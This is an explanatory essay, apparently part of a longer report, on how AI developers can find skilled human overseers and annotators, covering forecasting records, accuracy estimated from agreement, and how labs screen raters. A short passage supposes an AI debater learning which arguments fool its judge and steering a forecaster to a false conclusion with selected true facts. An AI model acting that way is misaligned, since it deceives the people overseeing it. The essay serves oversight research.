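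Both groups underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most other people had underestimated it too. Superforecasters were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers one trend rather than many separate questions, since anyone who expected slow progress would have been wrong about most of it. But people who oversee AI have to understand that trend.

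The habits of good forecasters may have contributed to the error. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people forecast more accurately when their written reasons refer to similar cases and to the past, and less accurately when they dwell on the future. Relying on the past works well when the world changes slowly, but badly when a technology improves much faster than it has before. A track record shows skill under the conditions in which it was earned, and specialists may notice sooner when those conditions have changed.

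Top forecasters in one competition may not be the best in another. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, mentions a tournament in which a team that included one of its authors had a relative Brier score four times better than the official team of top forecasters. The review also describes the algorithm that the Good Judgment Project used to combine forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and high test scores, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. When such a combined forecast beats one by a group of experts, some of the advantage comes from the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that the individual forecasters were better.

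### Elite crowds and AI forecasters

An organisation that has found its best forecasters can rely on them alone or pool them with everyone else. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov et al., 2025) compared small crowds of elite forecasters with larger crowds of less accomplished ones, using both prediction markets, where people trade on what they expect, and polls in which teams state probabilities. The small elite crowds were more accurate under both systems, and the choice of system made no clear difference.

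This supports selecting skilled judges over simply adding more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the elite forecasters had also benefited from working in elite teams. Finding them took thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions over several years, so an organisation with a single urgent question would do better to ask a large crowd straight away.

The same pattern appears among AI systems. In a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten human professionals, a gap that could easily be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 AI forecasters finished 12 points behind. In the second quarter of 2025, the best AI team had trailed by 20 points.

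AI systems have now caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on questions generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, and on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still led. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

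The human scores in that comparison are extrapolated from superforecasters' predictions that the institute last collected in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The objection has some merit for the market questions, but not for the questions generated from statistics, on which AI systems had matched the superforecasters by May. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that we still don't know how well AI systems do on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

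AI forecasting systems make it harder to choose people by their forecasting records. A candidate with an excellent recent record on a public site may have submitted an AI system's forecasts. Developers who want to measure a person's own judgment would have to supervise the forecasting or rely on records from before about 2025, which become less informative as they age.

### Forecasting and judging arguments

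A person who judges arguments could build a track record much as a forecaster does. Both give verdicts that someone can score, and both can state a probability and learn later whether it was a good one. Mellers and colleagues attribute some of their forecasters' skill to practice on more than 100 questions with constant feedback. Some people became reliably better than others at predicting world politics, even though its slow and untidy events seem hard to learn from. A developer could give overseers faster feedback than the tournament did, because it already knows the answers to seeded items.

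Forecasting skill also carries over between subjects to some extent. In Tetlock's study of experts, calibration inside a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. Mellers and colleagues found that people who did well on questions about one region tended to do well on questions about other regions, and those who did well on short questions tended to do well on long ones.

Forecasters don't face an opponent who benefits from their mistakes. The news may mislead them, and governments may lie, but whether Assad stayed in power didn't depend on what would fool a particular forecaster. An AI debater may learn which arguments work on its judge. Even the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded persuasion, didn't pay anyone to defend a false answer.

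Accurate forecasters revise their views often and in small steps as information arrives. This works well when nobody is choosing the information for them, but a dishonest debater could exploit it by presenting selected true facts that each justify a small revision. A forecaster serving as judge could then reach a false conclusion without hearing a claim that looks suspicious.

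## How can good judges be found when no one knows the right answers?

Forecasters can build a track record because events eventually show who was right, but overseers often judge questions that no event will settle. If an AI system summarizes what a hundred experiments imply about the safety of its successor, the developer may never find out whether the summary was sound. Overseers matter most on questions like this. Without known answers, the developer has to infer judging skill from something else, such as how often judges agree with one another.

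### Working out accuracy from agreement

Judges who are usually right will usually agree, while two people who guess will agree only half the time. Suppose two judges decide whether each output in a batch is sound or flawed. Half of the outputs are flawed, each judge is as accurate on flawed outputs as on sound ones, and the judges err independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of outputs on which they agree is

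$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

which rearranges to

$$(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1) = 2a_{12}-1$$

One equation can't determine two accuracies, but three judges supply three equations, which is enough to find all three. Say the first and second judges agree on 74% of outputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

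$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so the first judge is right 90% of the time. Putting that back into the other equations gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. Nobody had to look up a single answer.

The same agreement rates would fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because judges who are usually wrong also agree with each other, so the developer has to assume the judges do better than chance. The method also needs more data than a test with an answer key. With 100 outputs, the first judge's estimated accuracy has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points with an answer key.

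Response bias causes more trouble. Two people who approve everything without reading it agree every time, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100%. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a more general method that deals with this by estimating a judge's error rates separately for each kind of case. They developed it for errors in patient records, and it works with any number of judges and more than two possible answers. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a data-labelling company's version, describes the two calculations that the computer repeats (steps 2 and 3 below). For sound and flawed outputs, the whole procedure is:

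1. Start with a provisional answer for each output, such as the share of judges who called it flawed.
2. Treat those answers as the key, and estimate how often each judge flags sound outputs and passes flawed ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is flawed, taking into account how common flawed outputs appear to be.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

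Suppose the 90% judge calls an output flawed and the other two call it sound. A simple majority would approve it. In step 3, the first judge's vote counts for odds of 9 to 1 that the output is flawed, while the other two votes together count for odds of 9.3 to 1 that it is sound. The probability that it is flawed is then 49%, so the output needs another look. Someone who clicks at random would have no influence, because they flag sound and flawed outputs equally often.

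### When most judges make the same mistake

These methods need judges to err independently, but they seldom do. Some cases are harder than others, so judges tend to go wrong together. If everyone is right on 95% of the easy half of a batch and 55% of the hard half, their true accuracy is 75%, but the agreement formula gives 82%. This overestimate matters little if the developer only wants to rank people.

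A shared misconception can reverse the ranking. Suppose five judges assess 100 outputs, half of them flawed. Thirty of the flawed outputs contain a fluent argument with a hidden error, and four judges share a misconception that leads them to approve all 30. The fifth judge catches 27 of them. On the remaining 70 outputs, each judge is right 90% of the time, and the judges err independently.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy implied by agreement |
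|---|---|---|
| Each of the four judges | 63% | 93% |
| Fifth judge | 90% | 62% |

A developer who dropped the judge with the lowest score would lose the only one who sees the problem. The Dawid–Skene algorithm would make the same mistake, treating the 30 bad arguments as sound and estimating that the fifth judge wrongly objects to about 40% of sound outputs. Hiring more people with the same misconception would only make the estimates look more certain.

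The effect also appears in less extreme cases. In the earlier example of a panel facing traps, judges were right on 80% of ordinary cases and 30% of traps, and traps made up a fifth of all cases. Someone who matched them on ordinary cases but was right on 60% of traps would be 6 percentage points more accurate overall, yet would agree with the other judges 2.4 points less often.

This problem is especially serious for AI oversight, because the errors that survive training on human approval are likely to be ones that most reviewers miss. Asking judges how sure they are doesn't solve it. Koriat found that people's confidence tracks how widely others share their answer rather than whether it is correct.

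### Agreement among doctors and forecasters

The damage from shared errors depends on how common they are in practice. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) tested a simple measure they call decision similarity, the average share of cases on which a person gives the same verdict as each of the others. They compared it with accuracy in four sets of yes-or-no judgments for which they knew the answers.

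| Judges | Cases | Rank correlation of similarity with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 images of skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 world events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

Good judges agreed with one another more than bad judges did, because bad judges made many different mistakes. The correlations between similarity and accuracy somewhat overstate the link, since both were measured on the same cases and a lucky guess that matches the majority usually raises both. But when Kurvers and colleagues picked people by their similarity to others on some cases and measured their accuracy on different ones, those people still did substantially better than average. 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify them.

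The method worked because most people were right on most cases. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that on cases the majority got wrong, people with high similarity were no more accurate than the rest. Selecting by similarity would therefore improve a team's ordinary work but wouldn't add anyone better at catching the errors that other members miss.

Ranking judges by similarity can also fail when bad outputs are rare. The moderate judge from the first section flags 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones. If 1% of outputs are bad, two judges like this agree 68% of the time. Someone who approves everything agrees with each of them 79% of the time and would rank first. A developer who uses this ranking should choose a batch in which bad outputs are fairly common, or use the Dawid–Skene method, which separately estimates how often each judge misses bad outputs and how often they flag good ones.

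Forecasters state probabilities, so researchers can measure how far each forecast is from the crowd's instead of counting agreements. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, put the crowd's forecast into the Brier score in place of the outcome. If the crowd's forecast $c$ is right on average, someone who states $f$ when the true probability is $p$ can expect a score of

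$$(f-p)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

The ordinary Brier score has $p(1-p)$ in place of the variance, so both scores are best when $f = p$. The proxy score may even be less noisy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the outcome (0 or 1) has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points around that probability, while a good crowd might be off by 10. This helps explain why comparisons with the crowd measured forecasting skill more efficiently than real outcomes did in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of 894 people.

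The crowd's average is usually too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues therefore moved it toward 0% or 100%, so that an average of 70% becomes 84%. On 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, proxy scores based on the adjusted average predicted people's later accuracy almost as well as real scores did. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a somewhat larger gap among 515 forecasters who worked alone. Proxy scores on one set of questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on another set, compared with 0.74 for real scores. Selecting the top tenth by proxy score would therefore give about four fifths of the gain from selecting them by past accuracy, without waiting for outcomes. Even with only each person's first forecast on a question, the correlation was 0.52, about twice the correlation for intelligence tests.

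Some of those forecasters answered at different times, which gave latecomers an advantage. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, removed it by having everyone forecast the same events at the same points before the 2020 US election. They scored people by the Brier score they could expect if the crowd's probabilities were right. For example, someone might give an event a 15% chance when the crowd gives it 25%. On the scale from 0 to 2, that person would score 1.445 if the event happened and 0.045 if it didn't, so the expected score is

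$$0.25 \times 1.445 + 0.75 \times 0.045 = 0.395$$

Among the 175 people who took part in all five rounds, expected scores on five or six of the questions correlated at 0.43 with real scores on the rest. In a talk on the study, Himmelstein and colleagues said that expected scores were almost as good a predictor as real scores on the same few questions. The method was better at identifying people who make large errors than at ranking the best forecasters. It didn't make large crowds more accurate, but a single forecaster with a top expected score did about as well as a much larger group picked at random.

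All these scores reward people for sharing the crowd's errors. If the crowd's forecast is 20 points too low, the best proxy score goes to someone who is also 20 points too low. Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress, so people who predicted it correctly would have received worse proxy scores. Developers also shouldn't tell candidates about this scoring method, since a candidate could do well by guessing what everyone else will say.

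### Surprisingly popular answers

Someone who knows a little-known fact often also knows that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used this to find right answers that only a minority gives. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of other people would say yes. Most people said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no but expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

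To see why this should work, suppose that 60% of people say yes when Philadelphia isn't the capital, and that 90% would say yes if it were. Voters know both figures but aren't sure which situation they are in, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is a majority but lower than predicted. Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule picks the best answer the evidence allows if enough people vote and they reason ideally.

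The rule also worked fairly well with real people. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

The art questions are the closest to an overseer's work, because expensive pictures, like serious errors in AI output, are rare. Shown a picture worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of putting its price above $30,000. A majority vote put it above that price only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that an unfamiliar picture was probably cheap, and a majority vote counts that assumption once per voter. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to classify a picture as expensive. A panel of overseers who all know that errors are rare might likewise approve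 an output that a substantial minority finds suspicious.

A developer could use surprisingly popular verdicts as a provisional answer key and see which candidates match them. Some evidence supports identifying skilled people by their predictions of others' answers. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used such predictions to combine forecasts from people without track records, and their method did better than existing ones on 500 yes-or-no problems. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, report that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to forecast accurately.

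The results are weaker for events that haven't happened yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried the rule on sports and elections in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2018 US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
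| 2018 US elections, high scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 2018 US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly from fan and betting forums | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Among people who had shown they knew the subject, the rule did slightly better than a majority vote, but the gains are small enough to be luck. The largest was three or four election races out of 110. For football, choosing people by a quiz improved the majority's predictions by 5 points, far more than changing the voting rule did. The quiz had an answer key because it asked about things like past seasons rather than future games.

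The rule can't help if nobody on the panel sees the flaw. It also depends on the dissenters being right. People with an eccentric view usually know that few others hold it, and if the majority doesn't expect anyone to hold it, that wrong answer will be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues add that someone who wants a certain answer to win can dishonestly predict that few people will choose it.

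### Getting answers another way

Sometimes a developer can create an answer key or wait for one. The most direct way to create one is to plant errors in sound outputs and see which judges find them. This assumes that the outputs were sound and that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The second assumption is doubtful for a well-trained model, because people can only plant the kinds of mistakes they think of, and the model's remaining mistakes may be of other kinds. A developer can check by collecting real errors that came to light later and seeing whether the judges who are best at spotting planted errors are also the best at spotting real ones.

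Other questions are answered by later events. An overseer might judge whether an AI system's proposed experiment will work or whether its code will still be working after a month of use, and the developer can score the verdict afterwards. This tests judges on real cases with the system's real mistakes, but questions that resolve within a month tend to be more concrete than those that never resolve. If overseers can block an output, the developer also seldom learns whether a blocked output would have caused harm, so it finds out about wrongful approvals but seldom about wrongful objections. Where it is safe, the developer can avoid this problem by testing judges on cases that go ahead regardless of their verdicts.

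Irving and Askell suggested comparing people's verdicts with those of people who had more time. In the simplest version, the same person judges an argument after ten minutes and again after a whole day. This needs no outside expertise, and it shows who makes hasty mistakes. But it treats the slower verdict as correct, which is reasonable only if time is all the judge lacks. Someone who misunderstands statistical significance will probably give the same wrong verdict after a day and get a perfect score for consistency. People may also defend their first answer, so it is better to have someone else give the slower verdict.

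Experts can write the key if they have much more time or information than the candidates. AI developers do something similar when they hire annotators who agree with their own researchers. Scoring candidates against an expert is still a measure of agreement, and the formula Kurvers and colleagues use shows what it can achieve. If the expert is right with probability $q$ and errs independently of the candidates, the gap between two candidates' expected scores is

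$$(p_1 - p_2)(2q-1)$$

When candidates are scored against an expert who is right 75% of the time, a real 10-point difference in accuracy between two candidates shows up as only 5 points. The ranking is still correct on average, but the developer needs about four times as many cases to detect the difference as reliably as with a perfect answer key. More cases won't help if the expert shares the candidates' misconceptions.

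Expert time is expensive, so the developer should use it on the outputs that reveal the most about the judges. In the example of the five judges, the fifth disagrees with all four others on about 32 of the 100 outputs and is right on 27 of them. An expert who carefully checked ten of those 32 would probably side with the fifth judge on eight or nine, and the developer would know that the agreement scores had ranked the best judge last.

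## How do AI developers screen the people who rate model outputs?

AI developers rarely have an answer key for testing annotators, the people they pay to label, rank or correct a model's outputs. Nobody can look up which of two summaries is better, so most have used their own opinions instead. They label some examples themselves, give candidates the same examples, and keep the people who agree with them.

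OpenAI turned to this method after leaving quality control to a supplier. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training models on the choices of workers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Each worker picked the best of four outputs, so guessing would match a researcher's choice 25% of the time. The workers matched it 38% of the time on summaries and 44% on a sentiment task. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

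### Agreement with the researchers

For its next project on summaries, OpenAI trained and managed the annotators itself. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), recruits began with paid training in which they chose the better of two summaries. For some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept recruits who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the lowest performers. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare annotators.

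On summaries from one model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If one summary in each pair really is better and people err independently, the agreement formula from the last section implies that each researcher is right 84% of the time and each annotator 90%. Annotators may have applied the researchers' rules more carefully than the researchers did, but the margins of error (2 and 4 points) are large enough that the gap could be due to chance. Researchers who discussed a pair agreed about 95% of the time, so many of their initial disagreements were probably oversights, though some researchers may have given way to a colleague.

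InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had to handle a much wider range of requests, some of them offensive or dangerous. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe choosing about 40 contractors by four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political (a cut-off of about 75%)
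- agreement with the researchers' rankings of several outputs by quality (also about 75%)
- the quality of the candidate's own replies to sensitive prompts, as rated by the researchers (about 6 out of 7)
- the candidate's own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech

The cut-offs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, so the result doesn't support the idea that screening made the labels more consistent. The gap is probably too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that screening chose worse judges. People picked for noticing sensitive content may disagree more because some of them see problems that others overlook, and the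 two groups may have compared different outputs.

Anthropic screened raters by the quality of their conversations with the model and didn't require their ratings to agree with the researchers'. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better at judging its replies. They reviewed the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, although they suspected this sample was unrepresentative.

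Meta screened the raters for *Llama 2* (2023) with four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing, and candidates had to score 90% on its opening part to continue. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and candidates needed 80% agreement with Meta's criteria to pass. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers, and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote replies to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff graded the replies.

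The third test was strict, but with only 31 questions, luck could still greatly affect who passed. A candidate who generally agreed with the team 80% of the time would have a 23% chance of passing, compared with 81% for a candidate who agreed 90% of the time.

### A test with right answers

OpenAI was able to test correctness when it hired people to check mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels on individual steps in model-written solutions. Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the wrong steps. OpenAI admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers wrote this answer key too, but whether a step follows doesn't depend on their opinion, so a candidate who disagreed could prove them wrong.

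OpenAI then mixed 10 to 20 seeded problems into each of ten rounds of work. It removed people whose accuracy had dropped too far and used the results to write teaching material about common mistakes.

If each question is scored right or wrong, someone who is right 65% of the time has a 12% chance of passing a 30-question test with this cut-off. At 75% accuracy the chance is 51%, and at 85% it is 93%. The test would keep out most weak candidates but couldn't identify the best ones. The job was also easier than most oversight. Annotators saw the correct final answer, and only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached it, so they usually knew a solution contained an error and only had to find it.

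*MR-GSM8K* (2023), a test of how well models find mistakes in maths solutions, also used annotators who had passed a trial. Supervisors then rechecked a random half of the questions, and the researchers inspected about a tenth.

Seeded test items can measure people much more precisely when each person labels more of them. For *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020), participants sorted sentences by whether they contained a factual claim worth checking. About one sentence in ten was a hidden test item that three experts had already labelled. Of the 405 participants, 101 were rated top quality, and they saw an average of 99 test items each. With that many items, the score of someone who agrees with the experts 80% of the time would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points from chance alone. People can reasonably disagree about what is worth checking, so the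 answer key was again a matter of expert opinion.

| Project | What candidates did | Pass mark | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Chose between summaries | Minimum speed and agreement | Researchers' choices |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs | About 75% agreement on each | Researchers' labels |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Talked with a model | No fixed mark | Researchers' impressions of the writing |
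| Llama 2, 2023 | Graded and ranked answers (third test) | More than 26 of 31 | Team members' preferences |
| PRM800K, 2023 | Found wrong steps in maths solutions | 75% on 30 solutions | Researchers' labels, which anyone can check by doing the maths |

### What the screens select for

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for choosing annotators. Both exclude people who click at random. A test of agreement with researchers also favours people who follow the instructions closely and share the researchers' tastes and misconceptions, so it measures correctness only to the extent that the researchers are right.

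If each researcher is right 84% of the time, as the formula suggested for summaries, even a perfect judge would agree with any one of them only 84% of the time, and another researcher would agree 73% of the time. If the InstructGPT task was about as difficult, a typical member of the research team would have narrowly missed the 75% cut-off when compared with a colleague.

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether stricter selection would have helped. Leaving out the work of annotators with poorer agreement didn't improve the reward model, and leaving out labels given with low confidence made it worse. However, OpenAI had already dismissed the weakest annotators, so those who remained differed less in skill, and removing anyone's work also reduced the training data. Agreement tests also mainly remove random errors, which do much less damage in RLHF than systematic errors.

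Adding annotators seems to have worked better than dropping them. When three people judged the same pair, taking the majority choice raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts 78% for three people who err independently, so most disagreements with the researchers were probably individual mistakes rather than a view the annotators shared. OpenAI still usually collected only one label per pair, because it wanted to label as many pairs as possible.

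Agreement also depends on which outputs people compare. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people agree most readily when one summary is obviously better, and that a model may learn only superficial lessons from such pairs. A developer who rewards annotators for high agreement should therefore give everyone equally difficult pairs, or people with easy pairs will look skilled.

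Anthropic's method selects good writers, who may not be good judges. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on their choices had a similar weakness. In one test, the researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other explained the system fluently but gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The model scored the second much higher. Annotators chosen in another way might have produced the same result, but a writing test wouldn't favour people who know the number or look it up.

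### The market for experts

None of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey about themselves had a doctorate. By 2026, AI companies were paying lawyers, doctors, bankers and scientists to do this kind of work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers, including Mercor, Surge and Micro1, that find them for companies like OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

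As the market grew, developers published less about how they choose raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of AI companies' documents, describes the selection process for InstructGPT but found no further information for GPT-4 or later models. Brokers now do much of the selection. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by LatestLY said that its experts are "recruited, managed and compensated by third party suppliers".

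The best-described recent example is OpenAI's Project Mercury. Fortune (2025), citing documents seen by Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI enlisted more than 100 former investment bankers for the project, including some from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Applicants had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot about their CVs, then took a test on financial statements and another on building financial models (Fortune, 2025). The modeling test is a good work sample for the job, since participants write prompts and build models, but it is a weaker measure of whether someone would notice a mistake in a financial model built by an AI system.

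Other recruits face fewer tests of this kind. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Katya, a writer who had lost her work to AI. An AI interviewer asked her detailed questions about her CV, and a few weeks later Mercor offered her a job if she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. After that project ended abruptly, Mercor offered her another, rating a chatbot's conversations with real users, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. An interview about a CV mostly checks credentials, and monitoring software shows whether people are working, not how well they judge.

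Mercor says its network contains more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. A broker with that many candidates could select very strictly for judging skill if it had a good test. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, discusses how to interview people without relying on a general impression, but he has an interest in persuading customers that his company can find the right people.

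Katya's first project shows how the work has changed. She and several hundred others wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain, instead of choosing between two outputs. Other workers then reviewed what they had written. Developers can use one rubric to grade thousands of outputs, so a mistake in it may do far more damage than a wrong choice between two answers. Rubric writers also need a different screening test. A developer could use each candidate's rubric to grade a mix of sound and subtly flawed answers, and see how reliably the sound ones score higher.

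Specialists did far better than outsiders on GPQA, so developers may be right to pay for them, but this result doesn't show that specialists also give better labels. Esposito and Zhang argue that credentials alone don't identify the best people to write difficult test questions, because the writers also need to understand how AI systems fail. Their data from Micro1 include workers' credentials and a quality score for their tasks, so the company could check whether the two are correlated, but Esposito and Zhang use the data to study pay. The premium workers earned over their main job was about 28 percentage points higher for those on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest quarter, after allowing for credentials and experience. Buyers therefore seem to pay for the ability to do difficult tasks as well as for a degree.

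### Impersonation and help from AI

A qualified person can take an online interview or test and then hand the account to someone else. Background checks make this harder only if the broker also checks who does the work later. Seeded items can expose a substitute who is much worse than the person who passed, but not one who is nearly as good.

Annotators can also cheat on screening tests by asking an AI system for the answers. *Hands-On Tutorial* (2024), a guide to running annotation projects, recommends exams, control tasks, time tracking, limits on copying and pasting, rules against fraud and regular audits. These measures catch careless cheating, but an annotator can get around the limits on pasting by reading a question aloud to a second device. Current models could find the wrong step in most of the maths problems that OpenAI used to screen people in 2023.

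A test based on agreement may even favour cheats. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited through Prolific rated 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five people per reply. Agreement between each person's ratings and the average of the others' was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between ratings by o3, an OpenAI model, and the human average was 0.58. An annotator who had secretly copied o3's ratings would therefore have scored higher on such a test than a typical honest annotator.

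The researchers also tended to side with o3 when they looked into disagreements, so copying might have improved the individual ratings. But the developer could have gotten those ratings directly from o3 for much less. It pays people to catch mistakes that models make, and AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with the panel of nine models. If three members of a panel of five paste in the same model's verdict, that verdict decides every case, and the model's errors enter the training data labeled as human judgments.

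Developers could test candidates under supervision and plant errors in the material they rate that current models miss but careful people catch. Annotators who rely on a model would do badly on those items. Developers will have a harder time finding such errors as models improve.

### Whose preferences count

Screening also affects which values a model learns. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a concern that demographic imbalances among annotators can reinforce some cultural perspectives and marginalise others. Selecting annotators who agree with a company's researchers could make this worse.

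The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. If an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, a developer has no reason to keep annotators who think the dose is right. If people differ over whether a joke is offensive or a reply is too blunt, there may be no correct answer, and removing annotators who disagree with the researchers removes legitimate views.

Suppose 70% of candidates have tastes like the researchers' and agree with them on 85% of test items, while the other 30% have different tastes and agree on 70%. On a 30-item test with a pass mark of 75%, 93% of the first group would pass but only 28% of the second. The second group would make up 30% of the candidates but only 11% of the annotators, even though nobody intended to exclude them and the test contained no factual questions.

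Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their annotators' preferences and their own, and that the annotators clearly didn't represent everyone who would use or be affected by the model. In their survey of annotators, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. In a similar survey of 21 annotators for the summaries project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Both surveys were small and voluntary, but they suggest that the mix of nationalities can differ greatly between projects at the same company. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, recruited their Mechanical Turk workers in the United States.

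The choice of annotators may have mattered less than these figures suggest. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of annotators they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The unscreened annotators also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by a similar margin to the screened ones. But all five groups had passed the same screen, and people don't need shared values to prefer a much better model. Neither result shows how much the choice of annotators matters on questions that divide people by religion or politics.

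Dropping the screen wouldn't protect minority views by itself. In the example, suppose the two groups always prefer opposite answers to a question, and the model gives each answer half the time before training. Without screening, 30% of ratings would favour the minority's answer. By the formula from the first section, with $\beta = 5$, the trained model would still give that answer only about 1% of the time. Recruiting a representative group of raters helps little if training makes the model almost always give the majority's answer.

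Developers have to decide how to combine preferences as well as whose to collect. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects them, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. Demographic categories are a crude guide to preferences, since people of the same age and nationality often disagree. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tries to model people individually instead, by training a language model to predict how particular annotators will rate a text.

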